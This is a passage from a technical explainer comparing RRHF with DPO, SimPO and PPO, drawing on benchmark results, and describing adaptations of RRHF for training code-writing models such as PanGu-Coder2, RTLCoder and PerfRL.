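DPO can also rank A above B while B is still more probable. Suppose training has moved A only to −1.3 and B to −1.1. A's total has risen by 2 and B's has fallen by 1, so DPO scores A at 0.2 and B at −0.1, which puts them in the right order. RRHF's ranking loss would still be 0.2. Meng and colleagues found that in almost half of the training pairs a DPO model had ordered correctly by DPO's own score, the worse response still had the higher average log probability.

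### Does the missing margin matter?

Yuan and colleagues dropped the margin from BRIO's loss without reporting a test of its effect. The later papers provide some evidence on this, and most of it suggests that a margin helps when the loss has no reference model.

Meng and colleagues removed SimPO's two main parts in turn and measured the results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against its own. The win rates below are corrected for the judge's bias toward longer answers. In the Base setting, Meng and colleagues themselves trained Mistral 7B to follow instructions, while in the Instruct setting they started from its developer's instruction-tuned version.

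| Loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| RRHF | 11.6% | 25.3% |

Length normalisation mattered more than the margin in both settings, and RRHF already had it. The first two rows also help explain the gap between SimPO and RRHF. SimPO without its margin differs from RRHF only because it uses a smooth loss with its own scale and has no SFT term, yet it scored about five points higher in each setting. The margin added another 4.7 points in the first setting and 1.2 in the second.

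RePO's results suggest that the hinge itself isn't the problem. Wu and colleagues report that RePO, which uses a hinge with a margin, had win rates 0.2 to 2.9 points above SimPO's in four comparisons on three instruction-tuned models, one of them trained on two versions of the preference data. As they raised the margin from 0 to 1, performance rose and then fell, so a hinge that stops training on a pair once its order is right, as RRHF's does, stops too early. Even with a margin of 0.4, the share of pairs that no longer affected training grew from 48% to 58% between steps 200 and 400 of a 467-step run.

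RRHF's early stop may be partly harmless when training uses a reference model. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) found that adding a margin to DPO lowered its average win rate by 0.7 points, while length normalisation raised it by 1.8. They argue that SimPO's margin is a simple substitute for the reference model, because it sets a lead that the preferred response must exceed in every pair. RRHF has neither a margin nor a reference model, so if they are right, it has more to gain from a margin than DPO does.

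In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) compare RRHF with a similar loss that has a margin. They trained a simulated four-legged robot, which could already walk, to walk without using one leg. The training data were 1,280 pairs of recorded walks, with one walk in each pair marked as preferred. In some runs they reversed a share of the preferences to imitate careless labelling. The table gives average rewards over 25 runs. A robot trained directly on the true reward scored 3,900, and the original robot scored 1,700.

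| Loss | Correct labels | 10% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3,287 | 2,733 | 2,049 |
| RRHF | 2,789 | 1,730 | 330 |
| SLiC-HF | 3,255 | 2,329 | 1,135 |
| DPO | 3,528 | 3,082 | 1,519 |
| SimPO | 3,683 | 2,314 | −3,828 |

RRHF did worse than SLiC-HF in every column. Alfano and colleagues attribute this to where RRHF's ranking loss stops, since the two losses are otherwise very similar. When they removed the cut-off from SLiC-HF, the reward with correct labels rose to 3,774.

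RRHF also did worse than plain SFT, and the gap grew as the labels got noisier. A likely reason is the hinge in its ranking loss. Once the robot has learned the right order, correctly labelled pairs no longer produce a gradient, while reversed pairs count as mistakes and produce a full one. SFT also imitates some bad walks, but it gives them no extra weight.

The robot results are an uncertain guide to language models. All the recorded walks had the same length, so the test could not show any benefit from length normalisation. Alfano and colleagues also searched automatically for new losses that did well on the robot, and found ones that push harder as the lead grows. Several of these did badly when used to train language models. The researchers suggest that the recorded walks covered most of what the robot could do, whereas preference data covers only a tiny part of what a language model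 can write.

### Pushing worse responses down too far

A loss that keeps widening the gap between two responses after the model ranks them correctly can also make the model worse. Probabilities must add up to 1, so when the worse response loses probability, other responses gain it, and the better response may not be among them.

In an example from Xu and colleagues, a reference model gives three possible responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. People prefer the first to the second, and nobody has judged the third. DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of the first two have changed relative to each other, so it reaches its minimum whenever the second's probability falls to zero. A model with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 therefore minimises the loss as well as one that always gives the first response. PPO could not produce that model, because its KL penalty would be infinite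 for a response that the reference model never gives.

They then trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, and left many of the pairs out of the preference data. DPO made some of the omitted responses more probable. In one case the probability rose from 0.11 to 0.23, although the data contained no evidence that the response was good.

RRHF's ranking loss has no margin, which limits how far it pushes a response down. In the three-response example, the first two responses start level, so the ranking loss is zero and doesn't push the second one down at all. The SFT loss directs probability toward the first response. It is the negative logarithm of that response's probability, so it falls from 2.3 at a probability of 0.1 to 0 at a probability of 1. RRHF's total loss therefore rules out the bad solution that DPO's loss allows.

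SimPO has neither protection. Meng and colleagues found that a larger margin made SimPO better at ordering new pairs but lowered the average log probability of the preferred responses, and past a certain point the model's answers got worse. They used a low learning rate and varied training data to keep the model close to its starting point. They warn that a model trained with SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates.

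Mathematics is a good place to look for such damage, because changing one token can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Meng and colleagues trained on general chatbot requests and then tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Setting | Before | RRHF | SLiC-HF | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 4.8 | 33.7 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
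| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 37.8 | 39.7 | 40.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 44.3 | 48.8 | 38.7 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 66.1 | 66.6 | 49.8 | 50.7 |

RRHF lost only two or three points in three of the four settings. In the fourth, DPO and SimPO, which have no SFT term, lost 18 or more, which fits the idea that an SFT term preserves what a model has already learned. SLiC-HF, which has an SFT term like RRHF, had no large drop in any of the four.

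Mistral-Base is an exception. Accuracy there fell by five sixths under RRHF, more than under any other method, and the model's score on ARC, a set of science questions, dropped from 58.3 to 52.1. Meng and colleagues don't explain the drops. They tried weights from 0.1 to 10 for RRHF's SFT term but report the final settings only for SimPO. A low weight would have weakened that term's protection, but a single bad run could also be the cause.

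An SFT term can also lower performance. In the *RainbowPO* experiments, Zhao and colleagues added one to DPO with length normalisation, and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 44.3% to 39.9%. They trained an instruction-tuned Llama 3 on its own responses, so imitation may have had little to add. Alfano and colleagues started from Gemma 7B, which had no instruction tuning. On one dataset, replacing SFT followed by SimPO with training on both losses together raised the win rate from about 27.5% to 35.1%. On another, it made no clear difference.

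The best schedule in Alfano and colleagues' tests began with almost pure SFT and ended with almost pure SimPO. Its win rates were 35.4%, 39.4% and 41.6% in three combinations of model and data, compared with 30.7%, 37.9% and 32.8% for DPO. RRHF shifts in the opposite direction, because its ranking loss is strongest at the start, when the most pairs are out of order, and only its SFT term remains at the end.

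### RRHF against SFT, DPO and PPO

Xu and colleagues included RRHF in their tests on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues. They trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and scored its replies with a separate reward model. GPT-4 also compared pairs of replies to 100 prompts, with each pair presented in both orders. If the verdict changed with the order, they counted it as a tie.

| Method | Average reward | Against SFT: wins, ties, losses | Against the dataset's preferred replies |
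|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | – | – |
| RRHF | 0.523 | 29, 37, 34 | 28, 33, 39 |
| PRO | 0.529 | 34, 33, 33 | 37, 26, 37 |
| DPO | 0.611 | 53, 31, 16 | 55, 21, 24 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58, 29, 13 | 57, 21, 22 |

RRHF showed no gain over SFT. It won 29 of the 63 decided comparisons. Chance would give 31.5 with a standard deviation of 4, so RRHF wasn't clearly worse either. DPO and PPO both won by wide margins.

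This looks very different from the original human evaluation, in which RRHF beat the dataset's preferred replies by 59 to 11. The choice of training responses could explain much of the difference. Yuan and colleagues' model had also learned from Alpaca's responses, which were often better than the dataset's. Xu and colleagues don't say how many responses they gave RRHF or where these came from, but they trained their offline DPO on the dataset's pairs. If they trained RRHF on the same pairs, its result is about what we would expect, since Yuan and colleagues' models scored slightly below the preferred replies when trained on the dataset alone.

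The comparison with PPO is harder to explain away. PPO had advantages that offline RRHF lacks, including new responses throughout training, but those are part of what RRHF proposed to do without. Yuan and colleagues had found the two methods about equal, using PPO settings borrowed from another model. Xu and colleagues instead looked for what makes PPO work, and added three techniques one at a time:

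- Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in a batch so that they average zero and have a standard deviation of one.
- A larger batch uses more responses for each update. Their default was 512, compared with 64 in the basic version.
- A moving reference model slowly follows the policy, so that the KL penalty doesn't hold it too close to its starting point.

The table shows the effect on the dialogue reward and on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. The model trained for the programming problems was Code Llama with 34 billion parameters, and the figures are the percentages of problems it solved within five attempts.

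| Training | Dialogue reward | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| And a large batch | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| And a moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

On programming, whether PPO helped depended on its settings. The basic version solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as the SFT model it started from, which supports Yuan and colleagues' complaint that PPO is hard to use. But on dialogue, even the basic version scored 0.706, far above RRHF, so the three techniques can't alone explain why PPO only tied with RRHF in the original experiments. Xu and colleagues' runs also differed from those experiments in that they started from a newer model, trained for five passes and kept the version with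 the best validation reward.

### DPO's failures on safety and code

Xu and colleagues' DPO results show how a method simpler than PPO can fail at programming, though they did not test RRHF on it. They checked each program with the dataset's tests, so the feedback was nearly perfect. PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. For DPO, they sampled five programs per problem from the model and paired correct ones with incorrect ones, using the dataset's solution as the correct one when all five failed.

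| Code Llama | SFT | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| 13 billion | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| 34 billion | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |

These are scores on the introductory problems. DPO scored below SFT at every model size, while PPO beat SFT only with the two larger models. On CodeContests, a harder set, the 34-billion-parameter model could write 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten. It solved 15.2% of the problems after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. It solved none after DPO on the dataset's correct and incorrect programs, and much of its output was meaningless code. After DPO on its own programs, it solved 3.2%.

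RRHF's SFT term would have kept training the model on correct programs, which might have prevented such a collapse. Plain SFT did well here, so imitation was useful. But Xu and colleagues did not test RRHF on this task, so this is a guess, and it gives no reason to expect RRHF to match PPO.

In their safety experiments, DPO did worse when the stored responses were unlike the model's own, another weakness that offline RRHF could share. They took a Llama 2 model fine-tuned only on Alpaca's data and trained it further using a dataset of safe and unsafe answers. DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time and PPO 99.5%. When they first trained the model on the dataset's safe answers, so that its own responses resembled the preference data, DPO's figure rose to 71.8%. Four rounds of DPO on newly generated responses raised it to 99.9%, although the answers were much less helpful than PPO's. RRHF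 can include the model's own responses from the start, but a version trained only on a ready-made dataset would have the same mismatch.

### Results on AlpacaEval 2

Meng and colleagues give the broadest comparison, testing nine preference losses in four settings. They trained the two Base models on existing response pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. For the two Instruct models, they had each model write five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored the responses with a ranking model, and kept the best and the worst. The table shows length-controlled win rates.

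| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| RRHF | 11.6% | 25.3% | 12.1% | 31.3% |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9% | 24.1% | 12.3% | 26.9% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

Unlike in Xu and colleagues' test, RRHF improved on its starting model every time, by 3 to 8 points. It always trailed DPO and SimPO, and ranked between fourth and eighth among the nine losses. Its smallest gap to DPO was 1.5 points, with Mistral-Instruct. With the same model, it beat DPO by 18.1% to 16.3% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical requests, but SimPO reached 21.0%.

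Later papers have rarely trained new RRHF models. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) include RRHF as a baseline in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, but they copied its AlpacaEval 2 results from Meng and colleagues and downloaded the trained models for their other tests. Yu Meng is an author of both papers. The 2025 results therefore come from the same models and are not a replication.

They used MixEval, which has a general set of 4,000 questions and a harder set of 1,000. On the harder set, RRHF scored 0.380 with Mistral-Instruct, ahead of DPO at 0.355 and SimPO at 0.363. With Mistral-Base, it scored 0.312, behind DPO at 0.341 and SimPO at 0.347. On the general set, the same Mistral-Base model scored 0.600, no better than before preference training, while DPO reached 0.686. This model also did very badly on GSM8K, so the Mistral-Base run makes RRHF look weak on several tests. RePO's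 main comparison omits RRHF but includes eight other losses from Meng and colleagues' list.

### Was two responses per prompt a fair test?

Meng and colleagues gave RRHF two responses per prompt, while the RRHF paper used five or six. With two, RRHF has only one pair to learn from, and the ranking loss is zero if the model already orders that pair correctly. If the model's initial order is unrelated to the ranking, this happens on half the prompts, and on those RRHF is plain SFT from the first update. With five responses, the chance that all ten pairs start in the right order is only 1 in 120. Having only two responses hurts DPO and SimPO much less because they keep training on pairs that are already in order.

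For the Instruct models, the researchers had already generated and scored five responses, so RRHF could have used the three they discarded without any extra data. Discarding them did less harm than it might seem, however, because RRHF still imitated the best of the five. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the quality of that best response was the strongest predictor of the trained model's quality. This may be why RRHF came closer to DPO with Mistral-Instruct than with either Base model, although the same didn't happen with Llama-3-Instruct.

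Jin and colleagues provide indirect evidence that a longer list would have helped. They trained models for three rounds on the models' own responses and compared DPO's loss for single pairs with losses for whole lists. One of the list losses is based on a search-engine method called LambdaRank and sums a smooth loss over every pair in the list. It has the structure of RRHF's ranking loss but uses DPO's score.

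| Loss | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One pair per prompt (DPO) | 41.4% | 36.4% |
| All pairs in the list (LambdaRank) | 43.8% | 40.3% |
| Best against the rest, repeated (ListMLE) | 49.8% | 38.0% |

These are again length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Both list losses beat the single-pair loss on both models, by 1.6 to 8.4 points. In a separate test, performance also rose with the number of responses in the list, but the gains got smaller as the list grew. If RRHF gained a similar amount from longer lists, it could overtake DPO with Mistral-Instruct, but it would still be behind SimPO on most of these models.

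The learning rate may also have hurt RRHF's results. Meng and colleagues trained every method for one pass and searched four learning rates, from 0.0000003 to 0.000001. Their ordinary SFT runs used 0.00002, twenty times the highest rate in that search. Low rates suit losses such as DPO and SimPO, which can damage a model if they change it too much. RRHF worked with ordinary fine-tuning settings and three passes through the data in its original experiments, but the search did not include such settings.

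The comparison is still fair for anyone who has only pairs of responses, as in many preference datasets. All nine methods used the same pairs, and DPO and SimPO produced better results from them than RRHF did.

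## How was RRHF adapted to train code-writing models?

RRHF needs a ranking of the responses to each prompt. When the responses are programs, a computer can rank them by running them, without human judges or a reward model.

One problem in HumanEval, a set of Python exercises that OpenAI released in 2021, is to write a function that builds a pile of stones with n levels. The first level has n stones, and each level after that has the next odd number if n is odd, or the next even number if n is even, so a correct program adds 2 every time. *PanGu-Coder2* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows two wrong answers from other models. One adds 2 to odd numbers but only 1 to even ones, so it returns the right answer for n = 3 (3, 5, 7) but returns 4, 5, 7, 9 for n = 4. The other does the reverse, so it is right for n = 4 but returns 3, 4, 6 for n = 3.

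The two programs read almost alike, so a measure of word overlap such as ROUGE would give them similar scores. In their survey of code-writing models, Wang and colleagues note that similar tokens don't reliably mean similar behaviour, whereas unit tests check behaviour directly by running a program on known inputs. The tests have to be good, though, because the first program would pass if the only test used n = 3.

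Compilers and interpreters also report how a program failed, so even failing programs can be roughly ranked. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) describes research that uses these signals in place of human feedback, and lists PanGu-Coder2 as a method inspired by RRHF.

### How RRTF works

Shen and colleagues adapted RRHF to train PanGu-Coder2, a code-writing model from Huawei Cloud. They called their method RRTF, for "Rank Responses to align Test & Teacher Feedback". They argued that earlier reinforcement learning for code had gained little from using test results directly as the reward, that PPO was hard to train on large models, and that running tests during training was slow. Offline RRHF doesn't use PPO, and it avoids the delay from testing because every program can be run before training starts, on many machines at once.

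Shen and colleagues built their prompts from Code Alpaca, a public set of about 20,000 programming tasks. They had a language model rewrite the tasks repeatedly to make them harder, a technique called Evol-Instruct. This produced 100,000 problems with answers, which they cut to 68,000 using hand-written rules. They also checked for overlap with HumanEval and report finding no leakage.

The model to be trained, called the student, and stronger models, called the teachers, then wrote programs for these prompts. The student was StarCoder, an open code model with 15 billion parameters. The paper doesn't name the teachers.

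Each program was scored by one of four outcomes, from worst to best: it failed to compile, it crashed, it passed some tests, or it passed them all. With only four levels, ties are common, and a tie gives RRHF no ranking to train on. Shen and colleagues therefore broke ties in favour of the teacher, and they threw out any example where the student's program scored higher than the teacher's. They don't explain where the tests for these newly written problems came from, which is a serious gap because the scores depend on them.

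Training used pairs of one teacher program and one student program. With r for the score from the tests and p for the model score, as in RRHF, the loss is

ranking loss = Σ (r_teacher − r_student) × max(0, p_student − p_teacher), over pairs with r_teacher > r_student

The SFT loss on the teacher's program comes on top, with equal weight.

The main mathematical change is the factor in front. RRHF uses only the order of the rewards, as did Duan and colleagues when they ranked programs by speed, but RRTF corrects the model more strongly the worse the student's program failed. Suppose the four outcomes score 0, 1, 2 and 3 (the paper doesn't give the real values), the teacher's program passes every test, and the model gives it an average log-probability of −0.9 per token, compared with −0.5 for the student's program.

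| Student's program | Score gap | RRHF's ranking loss | RRTF's ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't compile | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Crashes | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Passes some tests | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Passes all tests | 0, plus any tie-break | 0 | 0, or more with a tie-break |

A researcher using RRTF has to choose the scores carefully, because multiplying all four by ten would make the ranking loss ten times as strong relative to the SFT loss.

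The last row shows that if the tie-break adds anything to the teacher's score, training can lower the probability of a student program that passes every test, merely because the teacher wrote another one that also passes. Shen and colleagues say they want the student to learn from the teacher, but the tests give no reason to prefer one program to the other.

RRTF also differs from RRHF in how it treats the student's successes. RRHF imitates the best response, whoever wrote it, so when StarCoder wrote a better program than its teacher, RRHF would have trained it on that program, whereas RRTF discards the example. The model therefore imitates only programs from a teacher, and the student's own programs serve only as examples of what to make less probable.

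### What 62.20% on HumanEval meant

HumanEval has 164 problems, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all the hidden tests for its problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs is correct. To estimate it, researchers draw n programs per problem, count the c correct ones, and average this over all problems:

pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k programs from the n − c wrong ones) / (ways to choose k from all n)

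For k = 1, pass@k is c/n, the fraction of sampled programs that are correct. If 20 of 200 programs for a problem are correct, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@10 is about 66%. Another version of pass@1 takes less compute because it uses greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token and writes a single program per problem.

PanGu-Coder2 solved 102 problems (62.20%) with greedy decoding, while StarCoder solved 54 (32.93%). Shen and colleagues also compared the two models on CoderEval and a set of LeetCode problems, adding WizardCoder, the best open code model at the time. CoderEval takes its functions from real open-source projects. The LeetCode problems all date from after StarCoder's training data ended, so StarCoder could not have memorised them.

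| Problems solved | HumanEval (of 164) | CoderEval (of 230) | LeetCode (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 54 | 87 | 33 |
| WizardCoder | 98 | 77 | 58 |
| PanGu-Coder2 | 102 | 88 | 72 |

PanGu-Coder2 made large gains on self-contained exercises, the kind of problem in its training data. On functions from real projects, it solved one more problem than the model it started from.

Results with sampling are similar on HumanEval, where the trained model has a pass@1 of 61.64% against StarCoder's 33.60%. With 100 attempts per problem, the gap shrinks to 91.76% against 79.82%. StarCoder could already write a correct program for most of the problems, and much of the effect of training was to make a correct program more likely on the first attempt.

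In spring 2026 CodeSOTA, a website that tracks benchmark results, listed HumanEval scores of 95% to 97% for leading models and described the benchmark as largely saturated. CodeSOTA attributes this to the small number of problems, many of which have only three to five tests, and to the solutions having been public for years. HumanEval+ addresses the shortage of tests by adding about 764 per problem, which catch many wrong programs that the original tests let through, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026).

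This problem is not unique to HumanEval. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. Newer coding benchmarks have also become outdated quickly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends replacing that benchmark because of growing contamination, only eighteen months after the company published it.

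### Did the ranking help, or the teachers?

PanGu-Coder2 added both a ranking loss and programs from stronger models to imitate to StarCoder's training. Training StarCoder on the same programs without the ranking loss would separate the effects of these two changes. Yuan and colleagues made this comparison for dialogue, but Shen and colleagues don't report one for code.

The closest comparison to PanGu-Coder2 is *WizardCoder* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which also started from StarCoder and Code Alpaca and used Evol-Instruct to make the tasks harder. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo wrote the answers, and the model learned from about 78,000 examples by plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It solved 98 HumanEval problems, compared with PanGu-Coder2's 102. Imitation alone therefore produced a gain of 44 problems over StarCoder, compared with PanGu-Coder2's gain of 48.

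The remaining four could easily be noise. PanGu-Coder2 solved 21 problems that WizardCoder missed, and WizardCoder solved 17 that PanGu-Coder2 missed. If the two models were equally good, each would win 19 of those 38 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. Shen and colleagues also saw changes at least as large when they compressed PanGu-Coder2 to 8-bit numbers to save memory. One software package raised its score by four problems and another lowered it by 18. PanGu-Coder2's lead on LeetCode, 72 to 58, is better evidence that it was the stronger model.

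Even if PanGu-Coder2's lead over WizardCoder is real, it may not come from the ranking. PanGu-Coder2's unnamed teachers may have been better than WizardCoder's teacher, gpt-3.5-turbo. PanGu-Coder2 also trained for much longer, making six passes through its data, while WizardCoder made about one and a third (200 updates of 512 examples each). Shen and colleagues found that PanGu-Coder2 needed three or four passes to reach its best results.

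Their only ablations varied the amount of data and the length of training. The greedy score was 51.22% with 18,000 examples, 53.66% with 38,000 and 62.20% with 68,000. The model trained on 68,000 examples solved 14 more problems than the one trained on 38,000, which is more than three times its lead over WizardCoder. All three runs used the ranking loss, so they don't isolate its effect. The smallest run is also harder to compare with the others because its reported number of steps per pass implies about 8 examples per update, while the other two used about 512.

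Most of the improvement probably came from imitating better programs, though the ranking's share is unknown. This reading would underrate RRTF if the teachers were weak, but nothing in the paper suggests that they were.

### Ranking hardware code

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner test in *RTLCoder*, using Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. They trained two models with and without a ranking loss on the same 27,000 tasks, with reference answers from GPT-3.5. Their paper cites BRIO and not RRHF, but its loss belongs to the same family, and a direct successor credits RRHF.

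For each task, the starting model wrote three programs, which joined the reference answer in a group of four. A program that passed a syntax check scored 1. One that failed got a score between 0 and 1 for its textual similarity to the reference. The loss combined a ranking term, with a margin, and ordinary SFT on the reference. These are the pass@1 scores on VerilogEval-Human, a set of 156 tasks with functional tests:

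| Starting model | Before training | SFT only | SFT and ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion parameters | 30.2% | 39.1% | 41.6% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 4.5% | 34.4% | 36.7% |

Imitation again produced most of the improvement, and ranking added a little over two points, or only about four tasks. But ranking also helped both models on the paper's two other test sets, so luck is a less likely explanation here than for PanGu-Coder2's lead on HumanEval.

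Surprisingly, ranking helped even though the scores were crude. Code for a working circuit and code for a useless one both scored 1 if the syntax was valid. Liu and colleagues would have preferred to test what the circuits did, but they could find no reliable way to generate such tests automatically.

Liu and colleagues also found a way around RRHF's heavy use of GPU memory. They first compute the scores without keeping the intermediate results, and work out how hard the loss pushes on each score. In the wine-stain example from earlier, those pushes are +2, −1, −1 and 0. The program then goes through the responses again in small batches and applies each push separately. This requires an extra pass through the model, but memory use no longer grows with the number of responses, and four consumer graphics cards with 24 GB each were enough. The method isn't specific to Verilog, so it would work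 for RRHF too.

Wu, Guo and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2024) cite RRHF in *ITERTL*, a successor to RTLCoder. ITERTL keeps RTLCoder's scoring but compares average log probabilities directly, as RRHF does. RTLCoder first converts them into shares that add up to 1, which can make the gradient vanish. ITERTL also keeps a margin, set at 0.3, and skips pairs whose quality scores differ by 0.2 or less, to ignore near-ties.

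Their larger change was to draw new programs from the model after each round of training, much as Yuan and colleagues had done with Alpaca. They also added a filter against programs that call on other modules without defining them, a common fault in the models' output. On VerilogEval-Human, using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a model with 16 billion parameters, the pass@1 scores were:

| | One round | Repeated rounds |
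|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 42.9% | 51.9% |
| With the filter | 51.9% | 53.8% |

Repeated sampling added nine points on unfiltered data, but the filter alone gave the same gain with a single round. With the filter, further rounds added only 1.9 points.

Researchers have since moved towards the functional checks that RTLCoder lacked. *Insights from Verification* (2025) trains Verilog models with feedback from testbenches, which feed inputs to a simulated circuit and check its outputs. In its comparison on a newer benchmark, the DeepSeek-Coder version of RTLCoder produced a working circuit on 43.5% of first attempts, compared with 26.5% for plain DeepSeek-Coder. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger general-purpose model, did so on 56.8%.

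## How was RRHF used to make programs faster?

Checking outputs is enough to train a model to write correct code, but code optimisation also requires measuring running time, because the new program must give the same outputs as the old one in less time. Duan and colleagues used RRHF for this in PerfRL, which trains a small language model to rewrite Python programs. They first described PerfRL in *Leveraging Reinforcement Learning and Large Language Models for Code Optimization*, where they called RRHF an algorithm of medium complexity, and later published a revision.

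### Pairs of slow and fast programs

PerfRL learned from a dataset called PIE (Performance-Improving Edits). In *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (2023), Madaan, Shypula and colleagues built PIE from CodeNet, a large collection of solutions to programming-contest problems. Contestants often submit several solutions to the same problem, each a little better than the last. The researchers sorted each person's accepted solutions by date and paired each one with the next. They kept a pair if the second program ran more than 10% faster, the programs had fewer than 150 lines, and less than half of the lines differed. Because the same person wrote both programs, most of the text stays the same, and the few changes tend to be ones that affect speed.

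They also removed unused imports from the Python programs. Loading a library takes time, so deleting an unused one makes a program faster without teaching a model anything interesting. This left about 35,000 Python pairs for training, along with 88,000 in C++ and 3,600 in Java. In the Python pairs, the second program took 37% less time than the first on average. Each contest problem appears in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so a model can't do well on the test by remembering solutions.

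One example in the paper is a program that takes a number n and looks for the two factors with the smallest sum that multiply to n. The slow version tries every number from 1 to 1,000,000. The fast version, written by OpenAI's code model Codex, stops at the square root of n, because the two factors can't both be larger than that. When n is 10,000, it tries 100 numbers instead of a million.

Running times can be misleading, though. In a later version of their paper, Madaan and colleagues describe two CodeNet submissions of the same C++ program whose recorded times differed by a factor of 2.44. A pair of programs chosen from such records may therefore contain no real improvement.

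They measured a model's success in three ways:

percent optimised = improved programs / all test programs × 100

speedup = old time / new time

runtime reduction = (old time − new time) / old time × 100

If a program's time falls from 20 seconds to 5, its speedup is 4 and its runtime reduction is 75%. The average speedup and runtime reduction include only the programs that the model improved. To count as improved, a program had to pass all of its 5 to 10 tests and run significantly faster than the original. Madaan and colleagues checked the difference in speed by running each program 25 times and applying a statistical test.

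### From imitation to four candidates

Duan and colleagues started with CodeT5, a code model with 60 million parameters. It takes an instruction to make a program faster, followed by the program, and outputs a new program. They first gave it one pass of SFT on about 36,000 pairs of Python programs, training it to reproduce the faster program in each pair. After this pass, it improved none of the test programs.

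The RRHF stage came next. For each slow program, it used four candidates:

- two random samples from the model, each token drawn from the 50 most probable ones
- one greedy sample
- the faster program from the dataset

Duan and colleagues added the dataset's program because most of the model's early attempts contained errors and failed their tests, which left nothing good to learn from. Larger models have the same difficulty. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), whose models include some with 7 billion parameters, about 40% to 50% of the groups in one run began with the same reward for every attempt, usually because every attempt had failed. Including a program known to work avoids most such groups.

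A Python interpreter then ran each candidate on a single processor core, and the result determined its reward:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Doesn't compile (for Python, a syntax error) | 0 |
| Crashes, runs out of time or fails a test | 1 |
| Passes every test but is no faster | 1.3 |
| Passes every test and is faster | 2 |

The top reward level is needed because correct programs can still be slow. In *RLPF* (2026), a model trained only on correctness solved 50.0% of its tasks but beat the baseline's speed on only 31.7%. The exact reward values don't matter, since RRHF uses only their order.

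Ties are common with four reward levels and four candidates, but the SFT loss trains the model to imitate only one program. When several candidates share the highest reward, PerfRL chooses a random sample first, then the greedy sample, and the dataset's program last. Duan and colleagues chose this order to encourage the model to discover its own optimisations. PanGu-Coder2's developers had instead broken ties in favour of the teacher.

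The model went through eight of these RRHF steps, each with new candidates and three passes through the data. The total loss was the SFT loss plus a constant times the ranking loss. Training took about 30 hours on one A100 GPU.

### One program and its candidates

Suppose the slow program is the one that tries a million possible factors, and the model produces the candidates below. Their speeds and model scores are invented.

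| Candidate | What it does | Result | Reward | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1 | Keeps the loop but checks each number more cheaply | Passes, 1.1 times faster | 2 | −0.6 |
| Random 2 | Tries only the numbers up to 1,000 | Fails on a large n | 1 | −0.8 |
| Greedy | Copies the original | Passes, no faster | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Dataset | Stops at the square root of n | Passes, 10 times faster | 2 | −0.9 |

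Random 2 contains a mistake that Madaan and colleagues found in practice. Some of the models they trained cut the running time by lowering a constant, such as the number of iterations, which works only if the inputs are small. If the tests had not included a large n, Random 2 would have passed and earned the top reward.

Five of the six pairs have different rewards, and the model ranks three of them in the wrong order. The copy outscores random 1 by 0.4 and the dataset's program by 0.7, while random 2 outscores the dataset's program by 0.1. The ranking loss is the sum of these gaps, 1.2. It pushes the score of the dataset's program up with a strength of 2 and that of random 1 up with a strength of 1. It also pushes the copy's score down with a strength of 2 and that of random 2 down with a strength of 1.

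The sixth pair matters most for speed. Random 1 is 1.1 times faster than the original and the dataset's program is 10 times faster, but both have a reward of 2. The ranking loss therefore never compares them and can't teach the model to prefer the dataset's program.

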